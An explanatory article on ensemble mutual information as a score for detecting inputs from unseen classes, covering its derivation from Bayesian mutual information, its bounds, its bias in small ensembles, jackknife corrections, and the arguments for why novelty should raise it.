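# Ensemble mutual information as a measure of semantic novelty

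## Background: ensembles, entropy and inputs from unseen classes

Researchers use a score called ensemble mutual information to detect inputs unlike anything in a neural network's training data. They train several networks on the same data from different random starts, and the score measures how much the networks' predictions for a new input disagree. A high score suggests that the input may belong to an unseen class, meaning a class with no examples in the training data.

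Such a score is needed because a classifier has a fixed set of outputs, one for each class in its training data. A network trained to tell four lung diseases apart has no output for "something else", so it assigns one of the four to a patient who has a fifth. This would matter less if the network's confidence always dropped on such inputs, because a doctor could then review the doubtful cases, but often it does not. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. One of the methods they tried was MC-dropout, which runs a single network several times with random units switched off and averages the results. It still labelled some of the letters as digits with near certainty. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, still counted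 overconfidence on unfamiliar data among the obstacles to using deep learning where safety is at stake.

### Probabilities and entropy

The last step in a classifier turns raw numbers into probabilities. The network computes one number per class, and the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Because of the division, the probabilities for the familiar classes add up to one even if the photograph shows an otter. A probability of 0.936 for "cat" therefore means only that cat is far more likely than dog or horse, assuming the animal is one of the three.

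Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over $K$ classes, it is $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. With two classes, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 50%, at 0.693 nats. It falls to 0.325 nats at 90% and 10%, to 0.056 nats at 99% and 1%, and to zero at complete certainty. Some papers use the base-2 logarithm, which gives entropy in bits; one bit is 0.693 nats.

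### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can have high entropy because of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data of the same kind one collects. Suppose a smudged digit looks equally like a 1 and a 7. Collecting thousands more digits with the same smudge would confirm that half are ones and half are sevens, but the next one would be just as hard to classify. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) gives coin flipping as the prototype. Epistemic uncertainty is due to limited knowledge, such as that of a network trained on only ten X-rays, and more data could reduce it.

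Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, the uncertainty caused by the smudge is aleatoric for a network that gets only the scan, but a second scan from a better camera might remove it.

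In Bayesian statistics, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of these numbers fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on other inputs. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings, and reweights each setting by how well it accounts for the training data to get the posterior. To predict a label, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the posterior. As Gillis and Trappenberg note, with unlimited data the posterior concentrates and the epistemic uncertainty disappears. The smudged digit would still be ambiguous.

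Bayesian mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the expected reduction in uncertainty about an input's label from learning the model's parameters, given the training data. If all plausible parameter settings make the same prediction, learning the right one doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. It is large when their predictions conflict.

A single trained network does not provide such a quantity. It has only one parameter setting, so Shaker and Hüllermeier treat all the uncertainty in its prediction as aleatoric. Its entropy may be high for both the smudged digit and a letter, in which case entropy cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a network of realistic size.

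### Deep ensembles and the score

A deep ensemble is a substitute that takes less computation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks separately on the whole training set, varying only the random initial parameters and the order of the examples. They recommend five networks as a default. An older practice, bagging, trains each network on its own random resample of the data, but it made their results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the probabilities given by its networks, which are called members.

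The score compares two entropies. The ensemble entropy is the entropy of this averaged prediction. The average member entropy comes from computing the entropy of each member's own prediction first and averaging afterwards. Ensemble mutual information is the first minus the second. For $M$ members, where $p_m(y \mid x)$ stands for the probabilities that member $m$ gives to the labels $y$ of an input $x$:

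$$\text{score}(x) = H\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[p_m(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose an ensemble has two members that each assign probabilities to two classes. If both give 50% to each class, the ensemble entropy and the average member entropy are both 0.693 nats, so the score, which is the difference between them, is zero. If one member instead gives 90% to the first class and the other gives 90% to the second, the averaged prediction is still 50–50 and the ensemble entropy is unchanged, but each member's entropy is only 0.325 nats, so the score is 0.368. Ensemble entropy is the same in both cases, while the score distinguishes disagreement between the members from uncertainty they share.

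The score is also zero if both members give 90% to the *same* class, whether they are right or wrong. If five networks all label the otter a cat with the same confidence, the score gives no warning. It is therefore useful for unseen classes only if networks with different random starts disagree on such inputs, which has to be tested empirically.

This formula gives Bayesian mutual information only if we treat the members as samples from the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, and others proposed the Bayesian interpretation.

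### New classes and new appearances

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is drawn from a different distribution than the training data, which can happen in more than one way. An otter shown to the network for cats, dogs and horses is semantically novel, meaning it belongs to an unseen class. A dog photographed in thick fog is an example of covariate shift. The image looks different from the training images, but its correct label, "dog", is still one of the network's outputs.

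*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin et al., 2022) defines the difference between covariate shift and unseen classes in terms of probabilities. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes while the probability of each label given the image stays the same. With unseen classes, both change. The difference also affects testing. A photo of a dog in fog has a correct label, so researchers can check whether a network's confidence on foggy images matches its accuracy. No output is correct for an otter if otters are an unseen class, so researchers usually test whether some score separates otters from familiar animals.

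Flagging the foggy dog is correct for a general OOD detector but a false alarm for a measure of semantic novelty. A score that responds strongly to fog could therefore do well on a test of general OOD detection and still be a poor indicator of whether an animal is new.

### Measuring detection

A score can be used as a detector by choosing a threshold and flagging every input that scores above it. The most common measure of performance, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and three OOD images score 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60. The OOD image has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. A score unrelated to novelty would have an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect score would have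 an AUROC of 100%.

The other common measure, FPR@95, is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a true positive rate of 95%, and lower is better. When OOD inputs are the positives, FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. Some papers treat familiar inputs as the positives instead, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The two versions can differ a good deal for the same detector, so anyone comparing results across papers has to check which one each paper uses.

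AUROC and FPR@95 can also give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose a score ranks 90% of OOD inputs above every familiar input and the remaining 10% below every familiar input. Its AUROC is 90%, which sounds respectable. But to catch 95% of the OOD inputs, the threshold must drop below the scores of all the familiar inputs. The detector then flags every familiar input, so its FPR@95 is 100%, with OOD inputs as positives. This is a concern for ensemble mutual information because unseen inputs on which all the members agree rank at the very bottom.

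### Where the measure came from

The idea behind the score predates deep learning and was first used to choose which data to collect, not to detect unseen classes. Lindley in 1956 and Luttrell in 1985 used Shannon's information measure to design experiments. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, proposed ways for a learner to estimate how informative a measurement would be before taking it. He derived three criteria, depending on what one wants information about, and noted that all three share a weakness, which is that they assume the hypothesis space, the set of models under consideration, is correct. A classifier without an output for otters has a hypothesis space that doesn't include them, so the assumption fails for inputs from unseen classes, where people now want the score to help.

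Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made the idea practical for classifiers. Active learning aims to pick the unlabelled examples whose labels would be most useful, and the standard criterion is the expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior. This is hard to compute directly because the parameters may be numerous or even infinite in number, and each candidate input with each possible label requires a new posterior. Houlsby and colleagues rewrote the same quantity as a difference between entropies of predicted labels, which needs only the current posterior. The ensemble score later took the same form. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it favours inputs on which the averaged prediction is uncertain while individual parameter settings give confident predictions.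 They also explained that total entropy is a poor guide in classification because a learner that follows it keeps selecting noisy examples and examples near the boundary between classes. They applied BALD to Gaussian process classifiers, which place a probability distribution directly over functions, and not to neural networks.

Mukhoti and colleagues credit the version that averages over a finite number of networks to work by Yarin Gal in 2016. Deep ensembles appeared in the same year, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested them on unseen classes. They trained on digits and tested on letters, trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects, and trained on dogs and tested on images of other things. But in all three tests they measured ensemble entropy. To look at individual images, they used a separate measure of disagreement, which equals the ensemble mutual information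 multiplied by the number of members. Among the letters, the members agreed most on "I", which resembles the digit 1, and disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit. This was a qualitative check on a small problem, but it already shows the difficulty. Disagreement seems to have depended on how a letter looked, although all the letters were equally unseen classes.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, gave the two terms their now-standard interpretation. They took the entropy of the averaged prediction as total uncertainty, the average entropy at fixed parameters as the aleatoric part, and the difference, which is the mutual information, as the epistemic part. Their networks predicted continuous quantities instead of classes. In one test, with 750 training points and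 noise that varied with the input, the epistemic part was high where data were sparse, but total uncertainty did not identify those regions. In a simulated control problem, the epistemic part peaked where the system's behaviour was hardest to learn, not where the data were scarcest. So mutual information need not track distance from the training data, even when it works as intended. The split also depended on how they approximated the posterior. One setting of their method gave results similar to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling technique that they treated as the gold standard, but other settings did not.

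*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) applies such measures to another kind of troublesome input, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

Mukhoti and colleagues first used the score as a measure of meaning. They reasoned that one more example from a training class would give a Bayesian model little information about its parameters, while an example from an unseen class would give it a lot. Mutual information should then be low for images that are semantically similar to the training data and high for images that are not. They computed the score from a deep ensemble and used it to steer an image generator towards familiar or unfamiliar content. They asserted, but did not prove, that an example from an unseen class gives a large gain in information, and most of the dispute over the score is about this claim.

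## The derivation: from Bayesian mutual information to an ensemble score

Mukhoti and colleagues made that claim about Bayesian mutual information, but they computed a score from a few trained networks. One exact identity and two approximations connect the two quantities. The same algebra shows when the score must be small regardless of the input.

### The identity

Let $Y$ be the label of a new input $x$, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $D$ the training data. Mutual information compares the joint distribution of $Y$ and $\theta$ with the one they would have if they were independent:

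$$I(Y;\theta \mid x,D)=\int \sum_{y} p(y,\theta \mid x,D)\,\ln\frac{p(y,\theta \mid x,D)}{p(y \mid x,D)\,p(\theta \mid x,D)}\,d\theta$$

The joint probability $p(y,\theta \mid x,D)$ is the product of $p(\theta \mid x,D)$ and $p(y \mid x,\theta,D)$, so $p(\theta \mid x,D)$ cancels inside the logarithm. Two assumptions simplify the remaining expression.

One assumption is that $p(y \mid x,\theta,D)=p(y \mid x,\theta)$, meaning that once the parameters are known, the training data add nothing to the prediction. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) state this conditional independence explicitly in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*. It holds for an ordinary network, which computes its output from the input and the parameters alone. It would fail for a classifier that looks up similar training examples to make a prediction, unless $\theta$ included the stored examples. The other assumption, which is easy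 to overlook, is that $p(\theta \mid x,D)=p(\theta \mid D)$, meaning that a new image without a label does not change the posterior.

With both assumptions, the mutual information becomes an average over the posterior:

$$I(Y;\theta \mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta \mid D)}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x,\theta)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x,\theta)}{p(y \mid x,D)}\right]$$

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this splits into two parts. The part with $\ln p(y \mid x,\theta)$ is minus the entropy of the prediction at a fixed $\theta$, averaged over the posterior. In the other part, $\ln p(y \mid x,D)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the averaging affects only the $p(y \mid x,\theta)$ in front of it and turns it into $p(y \mid x,D)$. This part is therefore the entropy of the averaged prediction, and we get

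$$I(Y;\theta \mid x,D)=H(Y \mid x,D)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big[H(Y \mid x,\theta)\big]$$

The identity is exact under the two assumptions. It is also standard, and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) cites Cover and Thomas's information theory textbook for it.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters from learning the label. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that Houlsby and colleagues used it in this sense, whereas people judging a prediction care about the label. Mukhoti and colleagues' argument depends on this symmetry because it concerns the parameters, while the formula uses only predicted labels.

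The label $Y$ can only take values for which the network has outputs. For an otter, the identity therefore gives the expected gain from learning that the label is "cat", "dog" or "horse", weighted by the model's own probabilities for these labels, and not the gain from learning that the animal is an otter.

### From the posterior to a few members

Both terms of the identity contain an average over the posterior. The ensemble score replaces these with averages over $M$ members:

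$$p(y \mid x,D)\;\approx\;\bar p(y \mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M p_m(y \mid x), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big[H(Y \mid x,\theta)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H[p_m]$$

The formula is approximate because it treats the members as draws from the posterior, although training from random starts need not produce such draws, and because it uses only a few of them. If the members were independent posterior draws, both averages would converge to the right values as $M$ grows, by the law of large numbers. But Wimmer and colleagues point out that training takes so much computation that $M$ is usually between five and ten. They expect ensembles of this size to miss the less probable predictions, which particularly affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose 5% of the posterior predicts "horse" for some image and the rest predicts "cat". The chance that five independent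 draws all predict "cat" is $0.95^5$, or about 77%, and the score is then zero.

Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, analysed the same estimator for designing experiments with finitely many possible outcomes. They showed that, under a smoothness condition, its mean squared error shrinks at the rate $1/M$. The typical error therefore shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{M}$, so halving it takes four times as many networks.

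Even if both approximations are poor, the score is still an exact mutual information, though a different one. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the mutual information between the label and the index of the member that predicted it. Suppose someone picks a member at random, draws a label from that member's probabilities and reveals only the label. The score is the average information the label provides about which member was picked. If all members make the same prediction, the label provides no information about the member, so the score is zero.

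### The score as divergence from the average

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $p$ from a distribution $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. The score is the mean KL divergence of the members from their average. To see this, write $p_{m,k}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, $\bar p_k$ for the average over members, and split the logarithm as before:

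$$\frac1M\sum_{m}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m}\sum_k p_{m,k}\ln p_{m,k}-\sum_k \bar p_k\ln\bar p_k=H[\bar p]-\frac1M\sum_{m}H[p_m]$$

This step is exact for any $M$ and any set of predictions. Wimmer and colleagues identify the result as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean KL divergence of several distributions from their average. In the previous section's example, where two members gave 90% to opposite classes, each member's divergence from the 50–50 average is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2=0.368$ nats, the same value as before.

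The score in this form needs no Bayesian interpretation. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) treat it as a measure of how diverse the members' predictions are, and say they are not particularly concerned with how well the ensemble approximates the posterior. One could also average the divergences between every pair of members. This gives an upper bound on the mutual information, as *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) notes, but the amount of computation grows with the square of $M$.

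Toure and Stephens (2026) point out in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that the KL form is also a sum with one term for each class, and that a class's term tends to zero along with its average probability. The term for class $k$ can be at most $-\bar p_k\ln \bar p_k$, or 0.046 nats for a class with an average probability of 1%. Disagreement about one improbable class therefore adds little to the score, even if some members assign it a probability many times higher than others do. With hundreds of classes, though, such terms can add up.

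### Four patterns of prediction

Suppose three members classify an image as a cat, a dog or a horse. The table shows four sets of predictions they could make, with entropies in nats.

| Pattern | Members' probabilities for cat, dog and horse | Ensemble entropy | Average member entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three give (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0 |
| B | All three give (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
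| C | Each gives 0.9 to a different class and 0.05 to the others | 1.099 | 0.394 | 0.704 |
| D | All three give (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.089 | 1.089 | 0 |

In A, the members are confident and agree. In B, they agree that the image is not a horse but are uncertain between the other two classes. In D, they are uncertain about all three classes, and in C they are confident but contradict each other. A label drawn from a random member in pattern C identifies the member it came from nine times out of ten, while in the other patterns the label gives no information about which member produced it.

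An otter can produce any of these patterns. The networks are trained only on cats, dogs and horses, so their outputs for an otter depend on which features they happened to learn. If all three learned to rely on fur and whiskers, they may all classify the otter as a cat, as in A. If they learned different features, they may produce C, the only pattern with a score above zero. An otter that resembles cats and dogs equally may produce B, and one that resembles none of the classes may produce D.

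Familiar animals can also produce A, B and D. A sharp photo of a cat gives A, a photo of an animal that could be a cat or a dog gives B, and a badly blurred photo may give D. A threshold of 0.5 nats on ensemble entropy would flag otters in patterns B, C and D, along with the ambiguous and blurred photos of familiar animals. The same threshold on the score would flag only the otters in C.

### How large the score can be

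The score is never negative, because it is an average of KL divergences. It is zero only if all the members make exactly the same prediction.

It also has an upper limit that depends on the number of members. The average $\bar p$ includes each member's own prediction with weight $1/M$, so $\bar p_k$ is at least $p_{m,k}/M$. The ratio $p_{m,k}/\bar p_k$ is then at most $M$, and no member's divergence from the average can exceed $\ln M$. To reach this limit, no two members may give any probability to the same class. There is a limit from the number of classes too, since the entropy of any distribution over $K$ classes is at most $\ln K$, and the score is the ensemble entropy minus something that cannot be negative. Together, these give

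$$0\;\le\;\text{score}(x)\;\le\;\min(\ln M,\ \ln K)$$

Christensen and colleagues prove the upper bound in one line, using the fact that the mutual information between two variables cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of values that either can take. For five networks and 1,000 classes, the limit is $\ln 5=1.61$ nats, although the ensemble entropy can be as high as 6.91 nats. The ensemble reaches this limit if each network is certain of a different class.

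Keeping the average member entropy in the calculation gives another bound, which matters more for detection:

$$\text{score}(x)\;\le\;\ln K-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H[p_m]$$

If every member's prediction has high entropy, the right-hand side is small. In pattern D, the average member entropy is 1.089 nats and $\ln 3$ is 1.099, so the score could not have exceeded 0.010 at that average entropy, even if the members had disagreed. Pattern C reaches its bound exactly, because the average of its members' predictions is uniform. With ten classes and an average member entropy of 2 nats, the score can be at most 0.303. So if an otter makes every network spread its probability over all the classes, as we might hope, that spread keeps the otter's score low.

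Xia and Bouganis use this tension to explain why the score can fail. They write that an ensemble with high average uncertainty is unlikely to be diverse, because high diversity requires members that "disagree confidently". With few classes, the bound guarantees this near the top of the entropy range, but with many classes it is only a tendency. Xia and Bouganis used five networks and 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Suppose each network spreads its probability evenly over its own 40 classes, with no overlap. The average member entropy is then high, at $\ln 40=3.69$ nats, but the score is still $\ln 5$, the maximum for five members. Below an average of 3.69 nats, the bound is above $\ln 5$ and therefore has no effect. Low scores in that range can arise only because the networks are unsure about many of the *same* classes, which is an empirical property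 of trained networks.

Confident members also restrict the score, as Christensen and colleagues worked out. If every member is completely certain, the ensemble entropy depends only on how many members vote for each class. With five members and three classes, the votes can split in only five ways, ignoring which class is which, so the score must be 0, 0.500, 0.673, 0.950 or 1.055. A value in between is possible only if at least one member is less than certain, which raises the average member entropy.

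As a result, the score and the average member entropy are linked when the latter is low. Suppose four members are certain of "cat" and the fifth gives 99% to "cat" and 1% to "dog". The average member entropy is 0.011 nats and the score is 0.003. For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement with the same ensemble entropy gives a higher score. They conjecture, with support from simulations, that the same holds for more classes. The restriction applies only where average member entropy is below $(\ln 2)/M$, or 0.139 nats for five members, so adding members shrinks the region. Within this region, the score is always smaller than the average member entropy near the point where every member is certain. One very confident ensemble can therefore have a much lower score than another without any difference in what the networks have learned.

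### Why small ensembles score too low

Even if the members are independent draws from the posterior, the score is too low on average. The bias comes from the ensemble entropy, since the average member entropy has the correct expected value for every $M$. The average prediction of five members varies from one ensemble to the next, around the average that infinitely many members would give. Entropy is a concave function, so these variations lower it more than they raise it. Rainforth and colleagues prove the general result that a strictly concave function of a noisy but unbiased estimate is too low on average, which follows from Jensen's inequality.

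Christensen and colleagues give the exact size of the shortfall. Write $\bar p_M$ for the average of $M$ members, $\bar p_\infty$ for the average over the whole posterior and $I$ for the mutual information. Then

$$I-\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_M\,\|\,\bar p_\infty)\big]$$

The proof takes one line, because the expected value of $\bar p_M$ is $\bar p_\infty$. The score measures how far the members are from their own average, which is closer to them than the true average is. The right-hand side is the distance the score leaves out. Dividing by $M$ underestimates the variance of a sample for the same reason, so statisticians divide by $M-1$ instead.

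When disagreement is small, this comparison becomes quantitative. Toure and Stephens expand the entropy around the average prediction. The linear terms vanish because the members' deviations average to zero, and the second derivative of $-p\ln p$ is $-1/p$, which leaves

$$I\approx\frac12\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{\mu_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\mathrm{Var}[p_k]$ are the mean and variance of the probability of class $k$ over the posterior. The same expansion works for the shortfall, except that an average of $M$ independent predictions has only $1/M$ of the variance. The shortfall is therefore about $I/M$, and

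$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]\approx\frac{M-1}{M}\,I$$

On average, the score is 50% too low with two ensemble members, 20% too low with five, and 10% too low with ten.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives an expansion of the same form for large training sets, in which the mutual information shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. Members then disagree little because the data constrain their predictions. So the factor $(M-1)/M$ is most accurate for inputs about which the training data provide a lot of information, but a novelty detector is meant to find other inputs. Toure and Stephens make the same point about their expansion and offer a check. For each class, they divide the next term of the series by the one they keep, and treat the result as unreliable if the ratio exceeds 0.3. In the extreme case where five members are each certain of a different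 class, the expansion gives 2 nats, while the exact score is 1.61.

The shortfall also differs from 20% when disagreement is large. If each posterior draw is certain of one of two classes, and half the draws favour each, the mutual information is 0.693 nats. The expected score from five members, averaged over their possible votes, is 0.577 nats, which is 17% too low. If each draw is instead certain of one of 1,000 equally probable classes, the mutual information is 6.91 nats, but five members can score at most 1.61 nats, so the score is at least 77% too low.

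### Corrections for the bias

Multiplying the score by $M/(M-1)$ would undo the bias when disagreement is small, but as Christensen and colleagues say, no such factor works for KL divergence in general. Toure and Stephens make a similar adjustment, though they don't present it as a correction. They estimate the variance in their formula by dividing by the number of samples minus one, so their approximation is not scaled down by $(M-1)/M$.

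An older correction applies when every member is completely certain. The ensemble entropy is then the entropy of a histogram of $M$ votes, and statisticians have long known that such estimates are too low. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) gives the leading error for $N$ samples with $m$ possible outcomes as $(m-1)/(2N)$ and credits the first correction to Miller. For the two equally favoured classes and five votes, the correction adds 0.1 nats, raising the expected score from 0.577 to 0.677, close to the true 0.693. The formula requires many more samples than outcomes, so it fails for 1,000 classes and five votes, where it would add almost 100 nats.

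Another approach is to calculate the estimate for several sample sizes, plot it against $1/M$ and extrapolate to $1/M = 0$. *ML-PWS* (2025) does this for the mutual information between experimental time series. The bias there has the opposite sign, because the estimate takes the negative logarithm, a convex function, of a noisy average at data points drawn independently of that average. Extrapolation works for either sign as long as the error is roughly proportional to $1/M$.

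Christensen and colleagues applied a correction to the ensemble score itself. They used the jackknife, which recomputes an estimate with each sample left out in turn. If $s$ is the score of the full ensemble and $s_{-i}$ the score without member $i$, the corrected score is

$$s_{\mathrm{JK}}=M s-\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M s_{-i}$$

This amounts to drawing a straight line through the scores at $1/M$ and $1/(M-1)$ and extending it to zero. It requires no further training or runs of the networks. The authors tried it on ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The mean score rose with the number of members when it was left uncorrected. The correction made the curves mostly flat, except where there were fewer members than classes and the limit of $\ln M$ still held the score down.

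The correction works for averages over many inputs but can be badly wrong for a single one. For the two equally favoured classes, the expected corrected score with five members is 0.721, which is 4% too high. In pattern C, leaving out any one member lowers the score from 0.704 to 0.463, and the jackknife returns about 1.19 nats, which exceeds $\ln 3$, the maximum mutual information for a three-class prediction. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may not remove the bias for small ensembles, particularly when some probabilities are close to zero, and that their bounds do not directly apply to corrected scores. If the members are not posterior draws, even a perfect correction would recover the score of an infinitely large ensemble, which may differ from Bayesian mutual information.

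For detecting unseen classes, the bias matters less than its size suggests. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, and multiplying every score by 5/4 leaves the ranking unchanged. Bias can affect detection only if it differs between inputs, as it does when the limit of $\ln M$ caps disagreement over many classes. Christensen and colleagues also tested detection with three classes of each dataset held out. Adding members improved detection with both the score and average member entropy, which has no such bias. The improvement is therefore more likely to come from larger ensembles giving less noisy values of both than from reduced bias.

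### Computing the score

The calculation takes one run of each member and a few sums:

```
function entropy(p):
    return -sum over classes k of p[k] * ln(p[k])    # count 0 * ln(0) as 0

function score(x, members):
    M = number of members
    for m = 1 to M:
        p[m] = softmax(members[m](x))                # K probabilities
    p_mean = (p[1] + ... + p[M]) / M                 # average the probabilities
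    member_entropy = (entropy(p[1]) + ... + entropy(p[M])) / M
    return entropy(p_mean) - member_entropy
```

The derivation requires applying the softmax function to each network's raw outputs, called logits, before averaging. Logits are easier to average, and some programs average them first and then apply the softmax. This gives a different distribution, proportional to the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, and the derivation does not apply to it. Suppose one member gives 98% and 2% to two classes and the other gives 50% to each. Averaging the probabilities gives 74% and 26%, and the score is 0.177 nats. Averaging the logits gives 87.5% and 12.5%, with an entropy of 0.377 nats. Subtracting the average member entropy of 0.396 nats then gives a score of −0.019 nats, but mutual information cannot be negative.

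Correct code can also return a tiny negative number, such as −10⁻⁸, when the members almost agree. This is a rounding error from subtracting two nearly equal entropies, and setting the value to zero is harmless.

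## The theoretical case that unseen classes raise the score

The algebra doesn't depend on whether an image belongs to a training class, so we need a further argument to expect a higher score for an otter than for a cat. The literature offers two. The first is that the model would learn a lot from an otter, and the second is that the training data don't constrain the ensemble members to make the same prediction for one.

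### Information gain

Mukhoti and colleagues expect mutual information to be low for known classes and high for unseen ones, because only an example from an unseen class would give a Bayesian model much information about its parameters.

However, "otter" is not a label the network can give, so every parameter setting assigns it probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior probability of each setting by the probability that the setting gives to the observed label. If the model were told that the animal is an otter, every product would be zero and the update would be undefined, so there is no large gain for the score to approximate. The score estimates the expected gain from a label among the known classes. This gain is large if plausible parameter settings make conflicting predictions, but the argument was supposed to establish that they do.

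Adding an output for unseen classes would not by itself repair the argument. Suppose the network has a fourth output, "other", with no training examples, and gives it an average probability of 0.1% for the otter. Learning that "other" was correct might change the posterior drastically, but mutual information weights each label by its predicted probability. The term for "other" can therefore be at most $-0.001\ln 0.001$, or 0.007 nats, and it stays small unless the model already gives "other" a substantial probability.

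Training on examples of an "other" class helps only if they resemble the unseen classes the network meets later. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The extra class helped the network detect bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

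The claim that images from known classes have low mutual information is also too strong. In active learning with a fixed set of classes, every candidate image belongs to a known class, and BALD selects those with the highest mutual information. If all images from known classes scored low, BALD would have no high-scoring images to select. A photo of a hairless cat may be very informative to a model that has seen only furry ones. The argument is more plausible for typical images from classes with many examples, but it then depends on how well the data cover that kind of image rather than on whether the class is known.

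### Lack of constraint

The other argument is that networks with different random initializations may extrapolate differently away from the training data. Training determines what a network does on the training images and, to some extent, near them, but functions that fit those images equally well can differ elsewhere. Xia and Bouganis describe this as an existing intuition in the literature and note that people tend to demonstrate it on low-dimensional toy data.

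Gaussian process regression is the clearest such demonstration. A Gaussian process assigns a joint normal distribution to a function's values at any set of inputs, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ gives their covariance. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on distance:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Values at nearby inputs are therefore almost equal, and values at inputs many length scales $\ell$ apart are almost independent. After training on $n$ inputs with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the function at a new input is

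$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_x^{\top}\left(K+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between training inputs and $\mathbf{k}_x$ those between the new input and each training input. With one training input, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, this becomes $1-e^{-r^2}/1.01$ at distance $r$. The variance is 0.01 at the training input, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, compared with 1 before training. The observation has almost no effect two length scales away.

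*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows the same behaviour in two dimensions. With an RBF kernel, uncertainty is low on the two clusters of training inputs and high around them. An unseen class that formed a third cluster some distance away would therefore have high uncertainty.

A classifier can behave like this only if its features distinguish an otter from the classes it was trained on, and it may not use the features that make an otter look unfamiliar to us. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. In its last hidden layer, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats, and a detector based on distance in that layer did little better than chance. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs. This was a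 single network, and the members of an ensemble might learn different features, but training doesn't push any of them toward features that separate the training classes from unseen ones.

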